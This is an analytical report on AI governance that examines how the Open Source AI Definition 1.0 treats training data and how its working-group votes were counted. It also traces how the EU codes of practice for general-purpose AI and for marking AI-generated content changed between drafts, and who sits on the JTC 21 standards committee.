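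Workshops in late 2023 adapted four freedoms from the free software movement: to use, study, modify and share a system. In early 2024, four working groups each examined one system to decide which parts a developer would have to release. The systems were Meta's Llama 2, the research models BLOOM and Pythia, and OpenCV, a library of image-analysis software. Of the 32 group members the Initiative lists, two worked for Meta and one each for Google, Microsoft, Intel and Samsung. The rest came mainly from universities, non-profits, public bodies and smaller companies, many of them in Africa.

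The groups' votes shaped draft 0.0.6 in March. Volunteers then tried to apply the drafts to 13 systems, and most couldn't finish because they couldn't find the necessary documents. Draft 0.0.9 followed in August. In October the Initiative held a two-day workshop in Paris on training data, the most disputed subject, but it released version 1.0 on 28 October, before the resulting white paper was finished.

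### What version 1.0 requires

| Part of the system | What the developer must release |
|---|---|
| Code | The complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data |
| Parameters | The trained weights and other settings |
| Training data | "Data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system |

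The code needs a licence that the Initiative has approved. The parameters and the data information need approved "terms", a looser word used because it is unclear whether copyright applies to parameters.

Under version 1.0, data information has three parts. The developer must describe all the training data, including any that it can't share. This description must cover where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all publicly available training data and where to find it, and all training data that third parties supply, even for a fee.

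Suppose a company uses two million past job applications to train a model that ranks new ones. If it released the data, an outsider could count how many applicants over 50 the recruiters had rejected, or discover that a third of the files were duplicates. If it released only data information, the outsider would learn which employers supplied the applications, what years they cover and how the company cleaned them. A rival with its own applications could then build a similar model, but it couldn't check whether the description was true or find a problem that the company had overlooked.

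The Open Source Initiative's explanations of the data rule are stricter than the rule itself. The Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts data into four classes and states that developers must share "open" data, meaning data that anyone may copy and pass on. The definition doesn't state this and requires a description and lists, so a developer could argue that a link to an open dataset is enough. The difference is small while the link works but becomes much larger if the dataset disappears.

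### The vote on training data

Group members marked which components people would need in order to use, study, modify or share each system. Mer Joyce, whose consultancy Do Big Good ran the process, added up the marks for each component and compared the total with the average across all components. Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* gives the cut-offs. A component with more than twice the average was "required", and one with 1.5 to 2 times was "likely required". Training data fell into the next category down, "maybe required".

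Joyce treated everything from "maybe required" downwards as not required. In *Report on working group recommendations*, she explains that she saw a big drop in votes at that point.

Six months later Sam Johnston, a developer working on an open-source AI project, recounted the votes. Open Source Initiative's *We heard you*, a thread on its discussion forum, contains both counts:

| Votes that training data is needed to | Use | Study | Modify | Share | Total |
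|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Initiative's count | 1 | 13 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| Johnston's recount | 6 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 28 |

In the recount, the BLOOM group contributed 11 votes, OpenCV 10, Pythia 4 and Llama 2 only 3. The counts differed because the Llama 2 group, unlike the others, could also vote −1 for "not necessary". When Joyce added the groups together, each −1 cancelled somebody else's vote. The Initiative conceded this in the same thread and apologised. Joyce said she had dropped the −1 option after the first group because it made voting too complicated. Johnston accepted that this was an honest mistake.

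Another critic, writing in the forum thread *Case-in-Point*, said that the error had let "the Llama team" exclude training data, and that the corrected vote would require it. But only two of the eight people listed in that group worked for Meta. By Johnston's count, Stefano Zacchiroli cast the most negative votes. Zacchiroli, a computer science professor who wanted training data to be required, was surprised to hear this. Johnston also reported that Meta's lawyer had voted against requiring data every time. However, he lists, by their initials, four people whose votes for testing data would add to the total for training data, and two of the four sets of initials match those of the Meta employees.

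Five of the eight lost votes concerned the freedom to use a model. Running a model doesn't require its training data, so the members who voted −1 on that freedom had a good case.

The Initiative says that the corrected count gave the same result. On Johnston's totals, this is narrowly true. The average across his 27 components is 19.6, so "likely required" begins at 29.4, and training data has 28. Johnston proposed combining training data with testing data, which would raise the total to 32, above that threshold. But his list also splits training code over several rows, because some groups voted on it as a single item, as the *Report from BLOOM working group* shows, and others didn't. Combining those rows too raises the average enough to leave 32 just below the threshold.

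The correction does more to weaken Joyce's reason for setting the cutoff where she did. In the recount, the totals around that point are 35, 30, 28, 27 and 25, with no big drop.

Adding up votes across the four freedoms was a worse problem, and it had nothing to do with Meta. The definition is supposed to guarantee all four freedoms, so anything essential for even one of them should be required. In the BLOOM group, training data and inference code (the code that runs a trained model) each got five votes as necessary for study. Inference code got another 13 votes under the other freedoms and finished ahead by 18 to 11. Training data could never do well under this system because hardly anyone thinks it is needed to share a model.

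The miscount therefore probably didn't change the outcome. Stefano Maffulli, then the Initiative's executive director, wrote in the forum that the vote had shown no consensus and had only provided a working hypothesis. Zacchiroli thought leaving out the data was a political decision, which the Initiative was entitled to make, and asked it to stop presenting the decision as the groups' consensus. In its published answers, the Initiative still cites the groups' preference for code over data as a reason for the rule.

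### The sponsors

The same critics suspect the Initiative's funders. A participant in *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI* named Google, Microsoft, GitHub, Intel and Meta as the Initiative's most generous sponsors and argued that its position matched their interests. Kühn notes that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, held the title of "Thought Leader" in the Initiative's first AI project. Johnston's *The Missing Third Leg* calls the result corporate capture. The security expert Schneier (2024) wrote in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that companies wanting both secrecy and the "open source" label seemed to have co-opted the Initiative.

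The Initiative does take money from companies, but it also credits a charity, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, with funding the outreach that brought in the African participants, among others. The critics infer influence from the sponsors' interests but don't point to any request from a sponsor to leave out the data. Maffulli replied under Schneier's post that companies like Meta were "vehemently opposing" the definition.

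Sponsorship does not seem to have bought companies a definition that covered their models. Llama 2 and Microsoft's Phi-2 did not meet it, although T5, an older Google model, did. None of the companies named as sponsors endorsed the definition at launch. Some companies complained that the process had moved too fast for them to take an official position.

This doesn't completely rule out influence by the sponsors. The large developers all kept their training data private, so a rule requiring its release would have disqualified them all, while the current rule lets them qualify later by publishing code and descriptions. An organisation that depends on these companies might also avoid upsetting them without being asked. The available records can't confirm or exclude that kind of influence.

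### Data that nobody may share

The Initiative's best argument against requiring the release of training data comes from medicine. A hospital may be allowed to train a model on patient records but not to publish them. Under such a requirement, its model would not qualify as open source even if the hospital released everything else. In federated learning, hospitals train a model together without pooling their records, so nobody has a complete dataset to publish.

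Copyright causes a similar problem for ordinary text. All Things Open notes that EU exceptions for text and data mining allow developers to train on copyrighted works but not to redistribute them. The rules also vary by country, so a developer who lawfully used a dataset at home can't promise that a user abroad may do the same. The dataset behind Pythia, one of the most open models available, faced a legal challenge in the United States. The Initiative argues that a strict rule would confine open-source AI to a small niche while its closed competitors trained on everything. In the launch press release, one supporter warned against an "ideologically pristine" gold standard that no model builder would meet (quoted in BigDATAwire, 2024).

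People can also change a model without its original training data by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on their own data. MIT Technology Review's *The tech industry can't agree on what open-source AI means* describes a large community adapting Llama 2 this way in early 2024.

Fine-tuning has limits, though. One researcher in the forum explained that if you change a training method and retrain on different data, you can't tell which change caused an improvement. Others worried about hidden biases and planted backdoors, which are harder to find without the training data.

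The medical privacy argument also justifies much less than the rule allows. Version 1.0 allows "unshareable" data without defining the term or limiting it to health records. A company could put a licensed newspaper archive in this category, or list it as obtainable for a fee that only a large competitor could pay. The Initiative compares paid data to a component that people must buy to build an open hardware design. But a component usually has a price that an ordinary buyer can find out, while an archive's owner may refuse to sell.

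### Two labels instead of one

Several critics proposed a second label. Karsten Wade, an open-source community specialist, suggested "D+" for systems released with their data and "D−" for the rest. Johnston offered names such as "Open Source AI Lite". He cited the Lesser GPL, a software licence that makes a practical concession to proprietary programs under its own name.

Under this scheme the hospital could still publish its model under a different label. The medical example is therefore a weak argument against giving such systems another name, though it is a good argument against banning them. Zacchiroli, who is listed among the definition's endorsers, similarly thought that draft 0.0.9 was potentially a good definition that could improve matters in the industry, but that the broad name "open source AI" should require the data.

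Wade also proposed keeping one label and allowing only open data and data anyone can access, which would exclude paid and unshareable data. Johnston backed this in *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, where he says almost nobody still insisted on openly licensed data. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, would be acceptable even though it doesn't own the copyright in those pages.

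Wade's single-label proposal looks like the better compromise for general-purpose models. It avoids much of the legal risk, because developers would only have to use data that others already publish. It would still exclude the hospital, and public data can become unavailable. Zacchiroli pointed out that the proposal wouldn't give distributors such as Debian, a volunteer-run operating system project, the right to pass the data on.

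With a two-tier label, buyers who don't know the difference between the tiers might treat D− as good enough, and the *Label Confusion* model predicts that they would then learn less from either label. Johnston himself preferred a simple yes or no and saw two tiers as a fallback.

### The four tests for dilution

The drafts show little weakening. None of the numbered drafts from 0.0.6 onwards required developers to release training data, so that requirement was not dropped during 2024. Tech Brew's *A new definition of open source AI could clarify an industry debate* (2024) quotes the August draft as requiring enough information to recreate an equivalent system "using the same or similar data". Version 1.0 drops that phrase and specifies the descriptions and lists that developers must provide, which if anything makes it easier to enforce. Any loosening probably happened before there was a draft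 to compare. According to Johnston, someone at the first public meeting in January 2024 was already asking whether a detailed description might be enough.

The Open Source AI Definition is hard to compare with a text written without industry, because the closest one is the Initiative's own software definition, which grew out of guidelines by Debian's volunteers. That definition requires source code, and the two sides disagree about whether training data is source code. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which supplied the list of components for the vote, requires datasets, at least in its most open class. Companies fund much of the Linux Foundation's work, so a body close to industry can write a stricter data rule when it offers more than one grade.

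Whether the definition admits the wrong products depends on the freedom to study. A system that met version 1.0 but kept its data secret would give users the other three freedoms reasonably well and the freedom to study only in part. None of the approved models is a clear example of such a system. Maffulli reported that the developers who released their training code had also released their datasets, so in this small sample the code requirement had much the same effect as a data requirement. A company could still publish its code and keep its data secret.

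Mixtral's exclusion is better evidence that the definition is strict than Llama's. Llama's licence restricts what people can do with the model, so it would also have failed the old software definition. The French company Mistral released Mixtral under a standard open-source licence, but the model still failed because the company withheld other parts of it. The definition therefore requires considerably more than open weights.

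The definition's greatest weakness is that compliance is hard to check. To confirm that a skilled person could build an equivalent system, somebody would have to train one, which could cost millions for a large model. The Initiative has said it will review legal documents but not individual systems. The 2024 reviews weren't certifications, and the makers of two approved models, Amber and CrystalCoder, had assessed their own work. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* supports the definition but argues that it needs a compliance process that covers systems as well as their licences.

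### Who accepted it

In March 2024 Jonathan Torres, Meta's associate general counsel and one of the two Meta employees in the Llama 2 group, told MIT Technology Review that the company supported the effort to define open-source AI. Meta rejected version 1.0 of the definition when it came out. A spokesperson said that there was no single definition of open-source AI and that earlier definitions didn't capture the complexity of current models. Meta has also cited safety as a reason for withholding Llama's training data, an explanation that SiliconANGLE (2024) says few people believe.

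Maffulli told Davies, in *What is open source AI?*, that Google and Microsoft had stopped using "open source" for models that weren't fully open, but that talks with Meta had been unsuccessful. This is only his account, and the definition may not be the only cause of the change, because Google was already calling its Gemma models "open" rather than "open source" in February 2024, eight months before version 1.0 of the definition.

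Meta would have had less reason to reject the definition if companies had written it to suit themselves. But the Initiative has no trademark on the phrase, so Meta could join the process, dislike the result and keep using the phrase. The definition would have more force if EU authorities used it to interpret the AI Act's exemption for open-source AI.

### Proposals since version 1.0

Shortly after the launch, Slashdot's *New 'Open Source AI Definition' Criticized for Not Opening Training Data* reported a petition to recognise only the original software definition unless the community clearly agreed to a change through an open process. Kühn announced he would run for the Initiative's board to have the AI definition repealed and reissued as recommendations. He also warned that the by-laws let the existing board reject election results. The 2025 election ended in a dispute over the count, according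 to FOSS Force's *Petition Attempts to Force OSI to Release Complete Vote Count*.

The Initiative had planned to spend 2025 promoting the definition, collecting developers' experience with it and considering changes every quarter. Slides that the OSPO Alliance (2025) put online in January describe version 1.0 as the start of a conversation, to be followed by a working group that year and a further process in 2026. In July 2026 the definition on the Initiative's website was still headed version 1.0.

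Kühn doubts that later versions can fix the data rule, because developers who already qualify will resist losing the label. Shuji Sado, who has promoted open source in Japan since the 1990s and endorsed the AI definition, is less worried. He points out that the software definition took several years to get from version 1.0 to 1.9 before it settled. But those revisions came before companies had built much of their business on the term, whereas AI developers were already advertising their models as open source when the Initiative started drafting.

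## Comparing the drafts of Europe's codes of practice for AI

The numbered drafts of the Open Source AI Definition show little weakening. The drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI show more, and the drafters explain in the second one which changes they made for companies. The AI Act sets broad requirements for developers of general-purpose models, and the code describes steps they can take to comply.

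The strictest part of the code applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For these models the code comes close to a working definition of "safe", because it sets out which risks the developer must test for, who else must test the model and what the public gets to see.

### Who took part in the drafting

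In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates their drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text to 10 July 2025. The legal deadline had been 2 May. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336.

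Companies that develop models also had their own workshops with the chairs. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, reports that 15 US companies made up nearly half of the invitees. Everyone else attended large online meetings, where they couldn't unmute themselves or write comments. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and officials usually considered the top ten. Civil society groups didn't get their own workshop until after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

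Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. The claim about channels is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), an announcement that offered model providers dedicated workshops and said the chairs planned to invite civil society to additional ones.

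One argument for meeting the developers separately was that they knew things about testing large models that the chairs needed to know. Google thought developers had too little influence, and complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" them, which was true of the number of participants. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act hadn't required the Commission to include civil society.

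### Four requirements across the drafts

| Requirement | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every developer must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Discrimination moved to a list for "potential consideration" | Four, without discrimination, plus a duty to look for others | Weaker, partly restored |
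| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only if the model may add new risk or the developer lacks expertise | Harder to avoid | Required unless a similar model counts as safe or no evaluator can be found | Weaker, then stronger |
| Publication of safety documents | Risk framework and model reports, with redactions | Model cards accepted as a substitute | Performance indicators dropped | Summaries, where necessary | Weaker |
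| Copyright checks on other people's datasets | Reasonable due diligence | Assurances from the supplier, or sample checks | Reasonable efforts to obtain information | None | Stronger, then weaker |

### Discrimination and the list of risks

The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory must analyse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the developer describes how the harm could happen, tests the model and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

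The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) also listed large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) kept discrimination on the list and moved automated research under loss of oversight. It also added a second list, which included privacy, child sexual abuse material and the environment.

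This second list was slightly stricter than what it replaced, because it committed developers to considering every item, whereas the first draft had said only that they "may" identify such risks. Corporate Europe Observatory nevertheless presents the second list as the point where protection of fundamental rights began to weaken.

The third draft, in March 2025, weakened the code most by moving discrimination off the main list of risks. Developers would have to examine it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, objected that companies would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that members of the European Parliament had written to the Commission that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting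 and narrowing" the law. Some of the lawmakers protesting that month had helped shape the Act (Fortune, 2025), so they knew what it was intended to do, but that doesn't settle what the text they passed requires.

The final version restored some of what earlier drafts had lost. Developers must list further risks that could be systemic, using examples that include discrimination and risks to privacy and democratic processes. They then determine which of these are systemic for their model and analyse only those.

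Suppose a recruitment firm builds a tool for ranking applicants on top of a large model. The second draft required the model's developer to assess whether the model could lead to illegal discrimination against large numbers of people. Under the final text, the developer must consider the risk of discrimination but can then exclude it by arguing that it isn't specific to powerful models, since much simpler ones discriminate too.

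The AI Act partly supports that argument, because it defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. But the same definition includes harm to fundamental rights, which is why the lawmakers objected. A separate part of the Act regulates hiring systems directly. I'd call the change a weakening, though it has a respectable legal defence. A recruitment firm that reads "systemic risks assessed" in a model's documents can no longer assume that anyone checked for discrimination.

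### Outside evaluation

The drafts first moved toward what the companies wanted on outside evaluation, then away from it. The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing" before release but didn't explain what was sufficient. It also asked readers when such testing would be unnecessary or counterproductive.

The second draft required outside assessment only if the developer couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or lacked the expertise to assess the model itself. A developer that looked for an assessor in good faith and found none could rely on its own staff. In a note on these changes, the drafters report that providers had called the evaluation industry too young, said mandatory testing could be onerous, and feared it would turn into a system of official pre-approval. Other participants had asked for stricter rules than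 the first draft's. The drafters tried to satisfy both groups, but the new requirement was narrower than the first draft's, though much clearer.

The third draft made it harder for developers to exempt themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, welcomed this but thought the safeguards as a whole had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft. Industry bodies still complained of "burdensome" external assessments, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*.

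Despite the complaints, the final text makes outside evaluation the default and no longer limits it to developers that lack in-house expertise. Evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer. They should get adequate access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and the suggested minimum for most evaluations is 20 business days. A developer that can't find a qualified evaluator must treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

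The main exemption depends on an odd use of the word "safe". A developer can skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen, must score at most slightly higher on relevant benchmarks, and must have no known difference that materially raises the risk. A model can qualify as the safe reference without having had an outside evaluation itself if it went on the market before the code was published, the developer knows it well, and the developer has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

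This exemption is sensible for minor updates. Few organisations can do these evaluations, and spending a month on a cheaper version of an existing model would waste their time. The exemption also shouldn't cover the models people worry about most, because a much more capable model will score well above the old one. Still, "safe" in this code can mean little more than that a model was already on sale by July 2025 and there is no known reason for alarm.

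The glossary also gives companies a say in what the words mean, by defining "best practice" as whatever providers of these powerful models accept as best. Relying on this definition would seriously weaken the code, but many of the important requirements call instead for the "state of the art", which the glossary places beyond best practice. Developers still choose their own evaluators, and the code has nothing like the random assignment and central payment that made auditors in Gujarat more honest.

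### What the public gets to see

Publication requirements weakened more consistently than anything else in the safety chapter. The first draft committed developers to publishing their general framework for managing risk and a report on each model. They could redact commercially sensitive information if revealing it would do harm out of proportion to the benefit to society.

In the second draft, the drafters explained that providers had called publishing model reports overly burdensome and not required by the Act. They said they had therefore "eased disclosure requirements" by allowing commercial redactions, but the first draft already allowed these in almost the same words. The second draft's actual change was to let developers publish a model card or system card instead of a model report, which most of them already did. Its proposed performance indicators also included deadlines, such as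 five days after release for a model report, but the third draft removed all the indicators.

The final text requires only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Developers may cut information to protect commercial secrets without weighing secrecy against the public benefit. Models that qualify as similarly safe or safer need no summary.

Companies had a good legal argument here. COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) points out that the only public disclosure the Act itself introduces for these models is a summary of the training data. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for users' rights in copyright law, thinks a code may ask for more if that helps apply the Act properly. Regulators lost less than the public did. Developers must still give the EU's AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, but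 a firm choosing between two models can't read that version.

The second draft also gave developers more time to send their model reports to the AI Office. The first draft had the reports due before release. Providers worried that this looked like asking for permission, so the second draft made them due "by the time" of release and only encouraged developers to send them two weeks earlier. The drafters say they "clarified" the deadline, but they moved it, and the AI Office was no longer guaranteed a chance to read a report before the model was on the market.

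### Copyright checks on training data

Developers often train models on datasets that somebody else assembled, and these may contain pirated books or articles whose owners have refused permission. The first draft asked developers for "reasonable copyright due diligence" before they signed a contract for such data. The second required them to seek assurances from the supplier and make reasonable efforts to judge whether those assurances were plausible. Without adequate assurances, developers had to examine the dataset's description and a random sample of its contents.

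In confidential papers obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft argued that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof by making them prove their own compliance. An unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, asked the drafters to limit due diligence to "reasonable efforts". The third draft then asked for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The final copyright chapter contains no such check, though it still bars developers from collecting material from known piracy websites. Developers therefore have no specific duty under the code to ask whether a dataset from another company contains books from those sites.

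COMMUNIA's response to the third draft shows why one shouldn't count every softer phrase as a loss. It welcomed two changes that looked like concessions to industry:

- The second draft asked developers to make reasonable efforts to ensure "lawful access" to copyrighted works. The third told them not to circumvent technical protections such as paywalls. COMMUNIA thought the older wording risked creating a conflicting interpretation of what "lawful" means in EU copyright law.
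- The second draft tried to stop models from producing infringing output "recognisably similar" to works in their training data. The third covered only models that memorise works and repeatedly produce infringing copies. A parody can be recognisably similar to a song and still be legal, so a rule about similarity may lead developers to block lawful uses.

Authors may see these changes differently, since COMMUNIA speaks for people who use copyrighted works. But COMMUNIA wasn't defending the AI companies. In the same response, it criticised the third draft for only encouraging developers to publish a summary of their copyright policy, when the second draft had required them to.

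### Does timing prove influence?

The strongest finding in the Corporate Europe Observatory investigation is that Google and Microsoft used identical wording in their papers to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk, and the next draft made it one. The identical wording shows that the companies coordinated or drew on a common text, but the evidence doesn't show that their request caused the change.

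Other pressures pushed in the same direction. The Commission had made simpler regulation a priority, and the Trump administration was attacking Europe's digital rules. The AI Office also had doubts about the list. A note in the December draft suggested that it might belong in official guidelines instead, since "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for developers who never sign the code.

Arguments from timing also tend to leave out the requests that failed. Suppose companies ask for 20 changes and the drafters loosen half of the relevant rules for reasons of their own. About ten requests will appear to have succeeded even if nobody read them. The request on outside evaluation clearly failed, since the rule became stricter after industry had attacked it. The first draft already asked developers to review their framework annually, so the 12-month review in the final text is weaker evidence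 than it appears that the drafters responded to the unsigned industry paper's complaint about having to write reports every six months.

The drafters' notes are much better evidence than timing. The drafters cite providers' concerns as the reason for the changes to the publication of model reports and to the date for sending them to the AI Office. They describe the outcome on outside evaluation as a compromise between providers and others. No comparable note links the removal of discrimination or of the dataset check to a company's request, so the case there rests on matching requests with results.

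Comparing drafts can also understate influence, because the chairs held a workshop with providers and drew on the responses before publishing the first draft. The last formal consultation closed at the end of March 2025, before the dataset check disappeared. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) allege that leading US companies then had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. The allegation is worth taking seriously because Paul Nemitz was a director at the Commission until that year, but the article is an opinion piece and doesn't document the meetings.

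The investigation is limited because campaigners against corporate lobbying wrote it, several of its sources are anonymous, and it was published before the final text existed. It also overstates at least one change, saying that a prohibition on copyright-infringing uses became a duty to make reasonable efforts against infringing output. These were separate measures in the second draft, and COMMUNIA's analysis shows that the third draft kept the prohibition for everyone except open-source developers.

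Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultancies that supported the drafting. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award while working for the AI Office. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. A biased summary could affect a draft, but the investigators don't identify any passage that changed because of one.

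### Who signed

Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the code, as EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reports, and so did OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Meta refused. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

The many large developers that signed the code might have done so even if it was fairly strict, because the AI Act binds them whether they sign or not. A developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the law, which may take more work. The signatures therefore show that these companies preferred the code to the alternative, but not that the code is weak. Signing the safety chapter may also have required little change from companies that already did much of what it asks. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that the third draft largely drew on developers' existing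 practices and earlier voluntary promises.

Meta's refusal is equally poor evidence that the code is strict. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, the company announced in February 2025 that it wouldn't sign, before the third draft was out. In July it said the finished code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, which was also its complaint about the second draft.

xAI's choice is more informative because it allows a comparison between two parts of the same code. The company accepted mandatory outside evaluation but rejected copyright rules from which the dataset check had already been removed. One company's choice is weak evidence, but it fits what a non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory, that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright.

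Signatures probably mattered more before the code was finished. A voluntary code without the main developers would have embarrassed the Commission, so companies could threaten not to sign, which gave them leverage that other participants lacked. One civil society representative described the likely strategy as giving companies "enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati point out that the Commission could have made the code generally valid without any signatures. The companies' leverage therefore came partly from the Commission's wish to announce a long list of signatories.

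### The code on marking AI-generated content

The AI Act also requires developers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. A second code explains how to meet these requirements. Independent chairs again led the work, publishing a first draft in December 2025, a second in March 2026 and the final text in June.

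The first draft distinguished fully AI-generated content from content a person had made with AI's help. The second draft dropped this distinction. It kept two ways of marking content, a hidden watermark in the content itself and secure information attached to the file. Fingerprinting and logging, which let a developer check a suspicious item against records of what its system produced, became optional.

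The requirements again became lighter between these two drafts. Without the distinction, readers can't tell a retouched photograph from an invented one, but nobody has a reliable rule for where "help" ends, and publishers would have applied the two labels inconsistently. Making fingerprinting and logging optional more clearly weakens the code. Someone who wants to deceive people can remove the information from a file and may be able to damage the watermark, but can't alter the developer's records.

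These changes are harder to attribute to large AI companies, because many other participants also had reason to want a simpler code. Newspapers, broadcasters and advertisers would have to apply the labels, and small developers would have to pay for the records.

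## Who writes Europe's AI standards: membership counts and interviews

Companies could lobby the chairs who wrote the EU's codes of practice. In JTC 21, the committee that writes Europe's AI standards, company employees can draft the text themselves, alongside consultants, academics, trade unionists and anyone else a national standards body sends. Nobody publishes a list of the participants, and two attempts to count them differ on whether industry has a majority.

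### Two counts of the same committee

For *Bias baked in* (January 2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, then added some whom other members had described in posts as taking part and a few from conference pages. The European Commission cites a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. A representative of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) chairs that task group, so it had no obvious motive to understate industry's presence.

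| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Source | LinkedIn and other online profiles | Experts' own answers |
| People covered | 143 | No figure in the Commission's reply |
| Corporations | 54 (38%) | No separate figure |
| Consultancies | 24 (17%), included in industry | No explanation of how they were classed |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 (16%) | Part of a combined majority |
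| Civil society | 13 (9%) | Part of a combined majority |
| Others | 29 (20%) | Public authorities and "independents" are also part of that majority |

Both results could be true of the same people. Corporations make up well under half of the 143, and industry has a majority only if consultants are counted as part of it. If seven of the 24 consultants had called themselves independent on a form, and the 29 people in the last row also fell outside industry, most of the 143 would have been from outside industry.

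Either way of classifying consultants is defensible. A freelancer may have worked on safety standards for twenty years and take instructions from nobody. Someone from Deloitte or EY, which each had several people on the committee, may be there for a client that sells AI. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent, so an outsider can't classify each one correctly.

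Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that its list was also incomplete. The Commission put the membership at more than 200 at the time. If it was exactly 200, the list was missing 57 people, and the true share of corporations and consultancies could have been anywhere from 39% to 68%. The investigators saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention the committee online. That seems doubtful, because consultants can win clients by advertising a seat on JTC 21, while civil servants gain little from it. But large companies may prefer their staff to keep quiet about such work.

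The questionnaire has the opposite problem, since people chose whether to answer it. If industry supplied 120 of 200 experts, and 40% of them replied to a survey about inclusiveness compared with 75% of the others, 56% of the replies would come from outside industry. The Commission gives no response rate, and the results are on an internal platform that only members and a few officials can open.

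In January 2025 the Commission described the committee differently, telling Corporate Europe Observatory that "the industry still represents the majority of participants" and defending this as a normal feature of technical standards. Its reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026 relied on the questionnaire instead. The membership may have changed between the two statements, or the first may have been a guess, because the Commission said both times that it had no official statistics.

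Even by the less favourable count, the largest technology companies had few seats. More than half of the 54 corporate representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person there. US corporations supplied nearly a quarter, about 13 people, or 9% of everyone on the list. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, Amazon two and Google at least one. Huawei also had four. If these companies dominate the committee, as several insiders say, they must do it by some means other than outnumbering the other members.

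### Working groups and national votes

In JTC 21's working groups, experts speak for themselves and their employers, and they settle the wording of standards by consensus. In the full committee, national delegations vote, each presenting a position its members agreed at home in a "mirror committee". A company therefore needs people in the working group to shape a clause and in the mirror committees to win a vote.

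A few national bodies publish their mirror committees' membership, and Corporate Europe Observatory analysed three of them:

- In France, industry has more than half the members, academics and researchers 18%, and civil society 4%.
- In the UK, which still takes part in European standardisation, industry also has over half, and civil society has two members out of 89.
- In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members come from industry. The electronics company Philips has more branches on the list than civil society has organisations.

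These lists are firmer evidence than LinkedIn profiles because the standards bodies issued them. They support the view that industry holds majorities in the bodies that vote, although they cover only three countries. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that about 200 participants from 22 European countries attended the committee's plenary that November.

EU law gives four organisations a right to take part, which is meant to correct the imbalance. They represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers, and they can speak but not vote. The Commission pays them a total of about €4.2 million a year for work on all European standards, of which AI is a small part. ETUC, the workers' organisation, gets €366,000 of this. The Commission concedes that these groups still struggle with the length of the process, its cost and the way standards bodies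 are run.

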